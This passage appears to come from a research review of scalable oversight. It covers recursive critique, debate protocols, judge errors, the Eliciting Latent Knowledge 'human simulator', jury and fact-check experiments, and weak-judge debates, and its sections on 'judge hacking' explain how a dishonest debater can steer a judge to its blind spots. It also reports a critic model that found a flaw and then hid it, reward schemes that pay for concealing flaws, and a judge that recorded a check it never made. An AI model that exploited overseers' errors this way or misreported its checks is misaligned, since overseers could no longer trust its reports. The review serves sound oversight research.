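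Shao and colleagues later automated the scoring of new proofs. The verifier reviewed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every review that reported a problem. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews with the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it found no valid objection in any review, the proof counted as correct. This procedure completely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds of training.

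The meta-verifier checks only objections, so it can't catch a flaw that every review misses. The flawed proof then gets a score of 1, and the next verifier trains on it as an example of a correct proof, much as the reward model did with the sleep trial. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgment, but their main text doesn't give a false acceptance rate.

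A missed flaw also affects the model that writes the proofs. This model has to assess its own work, and its reward is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment scores well if it agrees with the verifier and if the meta-verifier finds it well founded. The table below shows the highest possible reward for a proof with a fatal flaw.

| What the model does | Verifier catches the flaw | Verifier misses the flaw |
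|---|---|---|
| Admits the flaw and scores its proof 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Claims the proof is complete | 0 | 1 |

The model earns more reward by being honest about the flaw when the verifier catches it, but loses almost a quarter of its reward by pointing out the flaw when the verifier misses it.

The finished system nevertheless did very well when mathematicians graded its best proofs. It attempted 24 problems from three competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, it wrote and revised many proofs until one passed all 64 of its own reviews or it ran out of rounds. The mathematicians judged 20 of the problems fully solved, all with proofs that had passed all 64 reviews. On the other four, the system typically identified the real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the reviews were meaningful, but four failures are too few to estimate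 how often a wrong proof would pass.

Passing all 64 reviews is also weaker evidence that a proof is correct than it seems. If each review had an independent 5% chance of detecting a flaw, about 4% of flawed proofs would pass all 64. If the model can't recognise a certain kind of flaw, every proof with that flaw passes.

### Does another level of criticism help?

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, and that the same holds at higher levels. They tested this with 32 graduates, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some participants answered a question. Others saw two of these answers with their reasoning, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also saw two critiques, criticised those and gave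 their own answer.

On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. But each higher level also drew on more people's work, so Wen and colleagues compared each one with a majority vote among lower-level answers that took about the same total effort.

| Test (64 questions each) | Majority vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
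|---|---|---|
| English reading | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 84.9% | 85.9% |

One question is worth about 1.6 percentage points, so in three of the five tests the second level gained less than one question over voting. The second level may have helped in mathematics, but most of its apparent benefit came from combining more opinions.

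In another experiment, people reviewed the work of AI models that outperformed them at the task. On harder mathematics questions, people alone got 44% right and the larger of two models got 63%. People who reviewed the model's answers got 69%. They got 70% when they also saw the model's critiques, and 66% with a further level of critiques. People could improve on a stronger model's answers, but adding levels of critique didn't steadily raise their accuracy.

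Wen and colleagues left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, because such questions produce uniform answers. This is reasonable for comparing critiques, but it removes the cases in which a model is most likely to repeat its own mistake at every level.

When AI models did all the criticising, they mostly failed to improve on their first answers. The next table shows how often two small models from 2024 gave the right answer after comparing two earlier answers or critiques. The three figures in each cell are for the first, second and third levels of criticism.

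| What the model compared | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two right | 64%, 90%, 93% | 98%, 97%, 99% |
| One right, one wrong | 42%, 47%, 51% | 56%, 56%, 52% |
| Two wrong | 14%, 5%, 3% | 1%, 2%, 1% |

When both inputs were wrong, the models almost never recovered, and Gemma did worse at higher levels. When the inputs disagreed, the models chose correctly only about half the time. Further criticism therefore mostly passed on whatever the earlier levels had produced. Stronger models with special training may do better, but a 2026 experiment with newer models, reported in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also found little benefit from prolonging an exchange. Removing the rebuttals after a critic's first statement made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy.

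*AudioRSI* (2026) reports the most favourable recent result, from a model trained to answer questions about sound recordings. For each question, the model wrote eight answers and 56 critiques of them. Training on these critiques together with checks of the final answers worked better than training on the checks alone or with a fixed judge added. The experiment covered only audio, and the answer checks supplied information that didn't depend on the model's own judgements.

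Other recent methods also rely on such outside information. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a stronger one, and a critique enters the training data only if it leads to a correct answer and passes a separate relevance check. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human critiques into general criteria, which a "Meta-Critic" uses to assess a reward model's critiques of other work. Such human critiques are expensive, according to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). In that paper, an imperfect substitute for them led to worse reward models and unstable training until the researchers also used the final outcomes.

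Correct answers and expert critiques can expose a flaw that every assistant in the chain has missed. But they are hardest to obtain for the tasks recursive reward modelling is meant for, where people can't evaluate the work without the assistants.

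## What if the judge is wrong?

Every oversight protocol eventually relies on a judgment that nobody checks. The theorems about debate assume that judgment is correct, so even a protocol with perfect soundness inherits any errors in the judgment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists systematic human error as a major problem for the correctness of debate.

### Errors that repetition can't remove

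Suppose a debate comes down to a question about a medical test. A disease affects one person in 1,000. The test is positive for everyone who has the disease, but also for 5% of people who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease? Many people, including many doctors, answer 95%. But among 1,000 people, about one has the disease and about 50 healthy people also test positive, so the right answer is about 2%.

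If a judge knows how to work this out but makes an arithmetic error, a majority vote among several people will usually correct it. A vote can't be relied on to correct the answer 95%, because many people confuse the share of healthy people who test positive with the share of positive results that are wrong. Similarly, a vote among copies of a model can't correct an error they share.

The judge's random mistakes don't favour either debater in the long run. But a dishonest debater who knows about a systematic error in the judge's decisions can steer the debate towards it.

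The *Cognitive Science* page of UK AISI's research agenda attributes systematic errors to people's prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues add that people can verify only what their expertise allows and are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

People do much better on the medical problem if someone splits it into smaller questions. How many of 1,000 people have the disease? How many of the healthy people test positive? What share of all positive results comes from people with the disease? The judge may still believe the answer to the original question is 95%, but the debate no longer depends on that belief.

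### Steering round the judge's blind spots

In May 2025, Irving described what a protocol would need in order to do this reliably. He models human judgment as a function

H : X → ΔY

where X is the set of possible questions, Y is the set of possible answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over those answers. The distributions allow for people who answer the same question differently on different days. A procedure M, such as the instructions for a full review, puts questions to H and combines the answers. The theorems about debate are useful only if the result, M(H), is safe to rely on.

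M(H) is safe only if M can cope with both random and systematic human errors. M can deal with random errors by asking often enough, but where people are systematically wrong, it has to ask different questions, as in the medical example.

Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of M. In practice, someone is more likely to have a procedure that would be safe if people made only random errors, and isn't safe with the people we actually have. He therefore suggests finding an assumption about human error that is plausible and that experiments can test, then designing a protocol that is safe whenever the assumption holds. His candidate is that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions:

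Pr(H answers *x* wrongly) ≤ ε, for questions *x* drawn from a distribution μ

Nobody has to know which questions those are. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to refute it. To protect against errors, Irving lets Bob reject the human answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions. If the debate reaches a question whose answer he rejected, Bob can replace that answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this much error, wherever it occurs.

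In the earlier example, Alice has to show that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption. Suppose μ contains only the 99 questions about these papers, all equally likely, and ε is 5%. Bob can then overrule the human judgment on four papers. If people accept 66 papers, Alice still has 62 and wins. If they accept 52, she is left with 48 and loses, even if all 52 judgments were right. Limits on sensitivity had a similar drawback, but they dealt with errors in Alice's answers. Here the human judgments themselves may be wrong, even if Alice reported them all faithfully.

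The choice of μ matters a great deal. Suppose people answer 99.9% of everyday questions correctly. They still get 1,000 in a million wrong, and trained debaters might steer every debate to one of those. The low error rate on everyday questions would then give no protection. Irving distinguishes everyday questions from the questions that debates between trained systems end on. Developers can see which questions these are by watching the debates, but they still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

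Bob also can't write down a full list of the answers he rejects, because there are too many possible questions. Irving proposes a version of cross-examination in which the protocol saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. When a question comes up, Cliff says whether he rejects the human answer and is then reset. The protocol also tests Cliff on random questions from μ to make sure he doesn't reject too many of the human answers. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate begins, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

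Commenting on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how to find the right value of ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it slightly, an option he admitted wasn't amazing. A value chosen this way shows how much error the arguments can tolerate, but it doesn't measure how much error people make.

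Another problem raised in the discussion is that Bob might be able to reject every answer that matters to a debate. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 1%, he can reject 10,000 answers. A debate about a contract may depend on only 300 answers, so Bob could reject them all and Alice would lose however good the contract was.

### What is true and what a person would believe

If the judge may be mistaken, it seems natural to ask the AI system what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why human approval can't show whether the system is answering truthfully.

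In one thought experiment, an AI system operates a vault with a diamond in it, and a person watches through a camera. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The person still sees a diamond and is satisfied, but the system can predict what the thief will do, so it has information somewhere inside it that the diamond is gone.

To get this information, the developers train a reporter, an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People reward the answers they believe are right. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person watching the camera would believe.

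| What happened | Answer the person rewards | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No | No |
| The diamond is gone and the camera shows a picture of it | Yes | No | Yes |

When the thief fools the person, the human simulator gets the reward and the direct translator doesn't. If the developers left out all cases in which the person might be mistaken, the two reporters would earn the same reward on the remaining cases, and the developers couldn't tell from the person's approval which one they had trained.

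More cameras, AI assistants or a debate would help the person catch more thefts. But a human simulator could learn to predict what the person would believe with this help. It would differ from the direct translator only where the person is still wrong, which is where the developers most need a truthful report. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also considered favouring reporters that are simple or need little computation, but described cases where training could still produce a human simulator.

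*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for a method that would work even in the worst case, so its argument doesn't show that training usually produces human simulators. It does show that a long record of answers people approved could come from either a human simulator or a direct translator.

### Does debate correct mistaken judges?

Debate would be less exposed to these problems if it could correct a judge's false beliefs. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. They picked ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft, and wrote pairs of statements about them, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject, for example that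 supersonic aircraft have never existed.

Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance, but the participants became more confident.

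About 42% of verdicts were still wrong after the debate. Confusion alone could also account for some of the 16-point gain in accuracy. With only two statements to choose from, random guesses would be right half the time, so a debate that left everyone confused would raise accuracy from 41% to about 50%. The actual result was only about eight points higher. Even so, the debates corrected far more people than they misled.

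A judge's confidence gave some indication of whether the verdict was right. Carro and colleagues combined these results with those of participants who later discussed the debate in groups. When people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% of their verdicts were right, but these made up only 28% of all verdicts.

Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also instructed some models to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack, and less well when judges have to give up something they already believe. But an instructed belief may not work like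 a real one, because the model may simply be following the instruction.

Another weakness of the study is that the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts in each subject check them. The debates were also short, with three turns of at most 100 words per side, and the subjects were unfamiliar but didn't require long chains of reasoning.

How debaters present a case can also sway the judge. In a study of 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*) found that a side's presentation shifted verdicts towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) add that even a correct verdict doesn't limit what else the arguments lead the judge to believe.

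### Would a jury do better?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call it "judge hacking" when an AI system exploits a judge's errors. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, by Carro and colleagues, shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

If three judges have blind spots that never overlap, at least two of them are right about every question, so a majority vote is always correct. If each judge is wrong on 10% of questions and the blind spots overlap only by chance, the jury is still wrong on 2.8% of questions. A dishonest debater who can find those questions and steer every debate to them will win every time. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial to know how a jury does on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average.

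UK AISI had proposed testing whether it helps to pool several people's judgments, give more weight to confident ones or let people talk first. Carro and colleagues tried all three. When they combined individual answers by simple majority vote, the group decision was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. When more confident people's votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. This was the best result for human judges, but more than a third of the group decisions were still wrong.

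Discussion didn't help. Participants who talked about the debate in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Juries of AI models did worse. Neither kind of voting significantly raised their accuracy, and seven judges were not reliably better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

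The copies tended to give in to the majority, especially when they were right. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the case for diverse juries, but the mixed panels also had different instructions about each judge's background, so we can't tell whether the models or the instructions made the difference.

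The debaters in all these experiments defended statements the researchers had assigned. They couldn't look for claims that would fool a whole jury, so the results provide little evidence about the worst case.

### A few fact-checks can make a judge worse

A judge can also check some of the debaters' statements before deciding. In 2026, a researcher posted the results of a small experiment that tested this on an online forum. An AI model wrote descriptions of three fictional continents, each about a page long, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the descriptions and debated each question three times, with one copy defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Because the continents were fictional, the judges couldn't already know the answers.

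One judge was another copy of the same model, and the other was a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. Both saw the debate but not the description. In some runs, they could ask a fact-checker, also a copy of the larger model, whether the description supported a statement. The following table shows how often each judge sided with the dishonest debater.

| Fact-checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
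|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The larger judge made about six mistakes in 318 debates without fact-checks and about 30 with two fact-checks. With 20 fact-checks it made none, but in only 39 debates. A judge with the same 1.9% error rate as without fact-checks would get all 39 right nearly half the time, so this doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none.

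The researcher read the debates that the judges got right without fact-checks but wrong with them, and found two causes. The larger judge usually asked about something true, or nearly true, that the honest debater had said, and the fact-checker wrongly answered "no". In one case, the judge asked whether the description stated that one side had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but didn't say whether anyone disputed it. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and took the "yes" as a reason to trust the rest of the argument.

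But part of the effect came from faults in the software. In *Testing failure modes of debate-style AI control schemes*, Maiorino reports that the software turned every "not addressed" reply into "no" and garbled nearly all the questions the judges sent. The first fault was itself a systematic error, so a judge who repeated the question about the penalty ten times would have got the same misleading answer each time. Maiorino and his collaborator withdrew the conclusions about the causes.

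They repaired both faults and had models judge the same 318 debates again. A few fact-checks now raised the error rate by 3.4 percentage points, about half the original estimate. Extra turns that contained no information raised it by 1.6 points, so part of the harm may come from the interruption. The improvement with larger numbers of checks didn't reappear.

The final run used newer models, new fictional worlds, 1,070 questions and seven judges. The judges were wrong 4.34% of the time without fact-checks, 5.11% with one and 4.29% with six. Maiorino calls the increase with one check "suggestive, not settled". The judges weren't supposed to ask the fact-checker for the answer itself, but about a tenth of their questions that got through broke or may have broken this rule. Most of the errors came from the weakest judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was wrong 21% of the time without fact-checks.

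In the same run, judges were wrong on 0.59% of questions when they read only the full description and on 2.41% when they could read it along with the debate. The debate therefore raised the error rate by more than the single fact-check did.

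## How often do weaker judges accept wrong answers from stronger models?

Maiorino could count his judges' mistakes because he knew the answer to every question. People want oversight protocols for work they can't check, but an experiment needs questions with known answers. Researchers hide the answers from the judge, then compare them with the verdicts the judge reaches under a protocol.

This is a simple form of sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The name refers to an AI system whose ability falls between those of two groups of people. For example, a chatbot may know more medicine than most people but less than doctors. People without medical training try to get reliable answers from it, and doctors then check how well they did. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who questioned an unreliable chatbot gave more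 accurate answers than the chatbot alone or people without it. Their study used an answer key in place of the experts, as most experiments on debate do.

### Debates about hidden texts

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. The debaters had read the text and the judge hadn't. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and found that these arguments didn't help judges answer the questions (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). In a second study that year, they added a round of counterarguments, which didn't help either.

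Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters were also people, but they could show the judge short quotes from the text. Judges chose the wrong answer 16% of the time after a debate, compared with 26% after consultancy. Debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between AI models made judges more accurate. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without one.

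These are large gains, but a judge who hasn't read the text has little information, and each accurate quote supplies some of what is missing. Someone who has to approve a long proof by an AI system already has the whole proof but lacks the skill or the time to check it.

Kenton and colleagues therefore tested debate both with and without hidden texts. They drew 128 questions from each of nine collections covering reading, mathematics, science, logic and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy on every collection, but their version of consultancy was easy to beat. A judge who answers without any help is a more demanding comparison.

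| What the judge can see | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| The debaters have a text that the judge can't see | Better than a judge without the text, but not than a judge who reads it |
| The judge sees everything the debaters see | Little or no advantage for weaker judges |

Much of debate's early success came from giving judges information they could have read for themselves if the texts had not been hidden. Experiments without hidden texts are more relevant to oversight, and their results were weak.

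### Five pairs of models

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) describes an experiment in which the judge could see the whole task and the whole answer. The experiment used 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a grid if it matched the solution exactly.

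In each of five pairings, a stronger model (the proposer) wrote an answer and a weaker model judged it. The skill gap was wide on the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% on its own and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, the judges' solve rates were 9 to 13 percentage points lower than the proposers'.

| Protocol | What the judge sees besides the task and the answer |
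|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy | Nothing |
| Consultancy | Two speeches in which the proposer defends its answer |
| Opening-only debate | A critic's first assessment of the answer |
| Debate | The critic's first assessment, then two speeches each from the proposer and the critic |

The proposer defended the answer it had found, and the critic, a second copy of the stronger model, could agree or disagree. In earlier debates, one side had to defend a wrong answer. The wrong answers in this experiment were therefore ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show how judges would cope with a model trying to deceive them.

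Elasky and colleagues didn't use accuracy as their main measure, because a judge can score well on it by accepting everything. If 74 of 100 answers are right, such a judge is 74% accurate. They used macro-F1, which they calculated separately for right and wrong answers and then averaged. For right answers, the formula is

F1 = 2 × (right answers accepted) / (2 × (right answers accepted) + (right answers rejected) + (wrong answers accepted))

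The judge who accepts everything scores 148/174, or 85%, on right answers. The formula for wrong answers is the same, but swaps "accepted" with "rejected" and "right" with "wrong". That judge scores 0% on it because they never reject a wrong answer. The average of the two scores is about 43%, which better reflects how uninformative the verdicts are.

On this measure, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the two Gemini models, by 15.7 with Claude Opus 4.6 and its judge Opus 4.5, and by 14.0 with the larger pair of Alibaba's open Qwen models. Debate made no clear difference with the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2 points) or with OpenAI's open gpt-oss models (+1.4 points).

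Macro-F1 doesn't measure how many wrong answers the judges accepted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the full paper on the experiment, reports false acceptances as a share of all answers. Dividing those shares by the proportion of answers that were wrong gives the false acceptance rates below. The consultancy figures for the Gemini and smaller Qwen pairs are rougher than the rest because those runs didn't use exactly the same answers.

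| Proposer and judge | Task | Wrong answers accepted in consultancy | Wrong answers accepted in debate | Wrong answers the critic endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 42% | 42% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 38% | 43% | 37% |

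In the three pairings where debate helped, it reduced false acceptances by at least a third. But even the best judge accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers, and the Opus judge accepted almost half. The judges rarely rejected right answers. After a debate, the Gemini judge rejected none and the Opus judge rejected about 1%.

The five pairings and four protocols gave 20 conditions. In 14 of them, false acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors, although most answers were correct in every condition. The exceptions were all four conditions with the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, and the two in which the Gemini and Opus judges saw only an answer to a puzzle. In that condition, the Opus judge rejected about a third of the correct answers. When it also saw the proposer's speeches, it no longer rejected so many correct answers, but it accepted many more wrong ones.

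One of the three gains depended heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and to test the program themselves. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's score rose from 69.2% to 77.4% in consultancy but barely changed in debate, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The sceptical instructions had led the judge to reject too many right answers in consultancy, where it heard only one side. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

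### When does a critic help?

All the stronger models were better at judging answers than at producing them. They solved 60–74% of the tasks but judged 76–91% of the answers correctly. Checking was easier than solving even in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so this can't explain why debate helped in some pairings but not others.

Elasky and colleagues instead propose two conditions. First, the critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help much. Second, the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

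To test the second condition, they had a Claude Opus model read a sample of the judges' verdicts on code and all of their verdicts on the puzzles, and note whether the judge had checked anything itself. The next table shows how often Opus found such checks when the verdict was correct.

| Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Opening-only debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
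| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

Debate didn't help two of the judges, and both checked less after a critic had spoken. The critic's opinion seems to have replaced their own checking. If so, adding a critic could make a review look more thorough while the judge does less.

The evidence is stronger for the first condition than for the second. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge could have got about the same score by copying the critic's verdict without checking anything. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the other two, so the experiment can't separate them. It also can't separate them from general ability, since debate helped the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish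 a law.

If the judge does about as well as the critic, the critic's mistakes limit what debate can achieve. The Opus critic was a copy of the model that had given the wrong answers, and it endorsed 51% of them even though it was free to object to all of them. According to the reviewing model, critics that endorsed a wrong answer had nearly always adopted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer against it.

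### What the transcripts show

Two of the three debates the paper prints in full don't match Elasky and colleagues' description, which affects how far we can trust the reviews of the judges' behaviour.

One is about a program that builds trees. A tree is a set of points in which every point except the root hangs from another. Each point's count is the number of points below it plus one for itself, and the tree's total is the sum of these counts. Given a number of points, *n*, and a target total, *s*, the program has to print a tree with *n* points and that total, or "No" if there isn't one.

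A tree with three points has only two possible shapes. If two points hang directly from the root, the counts are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the points form a chain, the counts are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. In general, the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a total as too small only if it was below *n*. Given three points and a required total of 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5.

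The judge accepted the program when it saw only the program, but rejected it after a debate. Elasky and colleagues write that the critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a counterexample, and that the judge then checked this. However, in the transcript, the critic endorses the program throughout. The judge itself came up with the case of three points and a total of 3, and ruled that both debaters were wrong.

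The judge may still have had a hint about the flaw from the critic's reasoning, which is included in the record of the critic's first speech. In that reasoning, the critic works out the correct minimum and finds that the program might fail. It then refers to an instruction to "always represent your position as correct" and goes back to defending the program. The proposer's next speech responds to "boundary condition concerns" that the critic had mentioned only in this reasoning, so the other models, including the judge, could probably read it.

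The judge also overruled the critic in the debate about a grid puzzle, which Elasky and colleagues describe accurately. The critic noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into two corners of its answer, which looked wrong, but dropped the objection and endorsed the answer. The judge returned to the point, found that the input appeared only once in each of the five examples, and rejected the answer. In both printed successes, the judge rejected a wrong answer that the critic had approved.

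The third debate is meant to show a judge ignoring a correct objection. The problem comes from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The task is to find the minimum number of points to block on an infinite grid so that no path of horizontal and vertical steps leads from the points within distance *n* of the centre to the points beyond. For *n* = 0, the answer is 1, because blocking the centre is enough.

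The judge was right to dismiss the critic's objection that the program fails for *n* = 0. In the full transcript, the program the judge saw handles this case on a separate line, which prints 1. The critic was objecting to a different program, one that multiplies *n* by 4. Elasky and colleagues instead say that the objection was correct and that the judge's table of checks described a line that doesn't exist.

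The proposer's program was still wrong. It rounds *n* up to the next power of two and multiplies by 4, so it prints 64 for *n* = 10, but blocking every point inside the circle that has a neighbour outside it takes only 56 points. The judge's table also lists 64 as the expected answer for *n* = 10. The problem statement gives answers only for 1, 2 and 3, so the judge must have taken 64 from the formula it was supposed to be testing. It recorded a check it hadn't made, though a different check from the one Elasky and colleagues identified.

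A reviewer can easily mistake a table like this for careful work. The figures on how often judges checked the answers come from a single AI reviewer, and Elasky and colleagues say that no one has yet compared its labels with human ones. The drop from 82% to 16% is probably too large to be an artefact, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The false acceptance rates don't have this problem because they depend only on the verdicts and the answer key.

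### Mistakes in the answer key

The answer key can be wrong too. Before this study, Elasky and Nakasako had run debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. Judges accepted 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the difference to problems with the tasks. In a later review, AI models found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

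One task asks for a series of dates that includes both the first and the last day. January 1 to January 10 should give ten dates, but the test required nine. The judge accepted both debaters' programs, which produced ten dates and so failed the test. The experiment would count this as a false acceptance, although the judge had read the task correctly. Faulty tests can also hide real false acceptances, since 243 tests were so weak that a trivial program could pass them.

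### Accuracy or an advantage for honesty?

Even with a perfect answer key, a judge's accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and the judge believes everything it says. The judge is 90% accurate, but the model would be equally successful if it lied. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, Jackson Kaunismaa and Arjun Panickssery propose measuring how much a protocol favours honesty:

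advantage = (average reward for defending the right answer) − (average reward for defending a wrong one)

In the example, the advantage is zero. They prefer this measure because a model trained on the judge's verdicts responds to differences in reward. A protocol that rewards truth and falsehood equally gives the model no incentive to be honest, however often the judge is right.

The 2026 results give a rough estimate of how much more reward a right answer gets, on average, than a wrong one. If an accepted answer gets 1 and a rejected answer gets 0, the difference is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For the Opus pair, it is 26 percentage points (96% − 70%) in consultancy and 52 (99% − 47%) in debate. For the smaller Qwen pair, it is about 46 in both. These figures may be too favourable, because the proposers gave their wrong answers by mistake.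 A model that could identify wrong answers could choose the ones the judge was most likely to accept.

### What happens as the gap grows?

Debate can help only judges that need help and are capable enough to use it. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the same 122-billion-parameter model that was debating, the score in consultancy rose from 69.2% to 80.5%. The score in debate stayed at about 84%, so the advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. With both the larger judge and the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points, which could be chance. The small Qwen3-4B judge gained nothing from debate. On tasks without hidden texts, Kenton and colleagues found only small gains from debate, and these too came when the judge was weaker than the debaters, but not too weak.

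Oversight matters most when the system under review is far more capable than its judge. Kenton and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were stronger, which gives some reason for hope. A more capable model argues better for the right answer as well as the wrong one.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A player 400 points ahead can expect to score about 91%. They then estimated how well people could oversee a much stronger system through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. For debate, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% at a gap of 400 points, and it fell further as the gap grew. The estimate comes from curves fitted to the results of games between models, so the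 exact figure is uncertain.

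## What happens when a model is trained to win approval?

The models in those experiments hadn't trained on their judges' verdicts. Once developers reward a model for winning approval, a false acceptance rate measured before that training may no longer hold. The theorems about debate describe which answers a judge could certify, so they don't settle what happens after such training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should make learning central.

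### How a rare mistake becomes common

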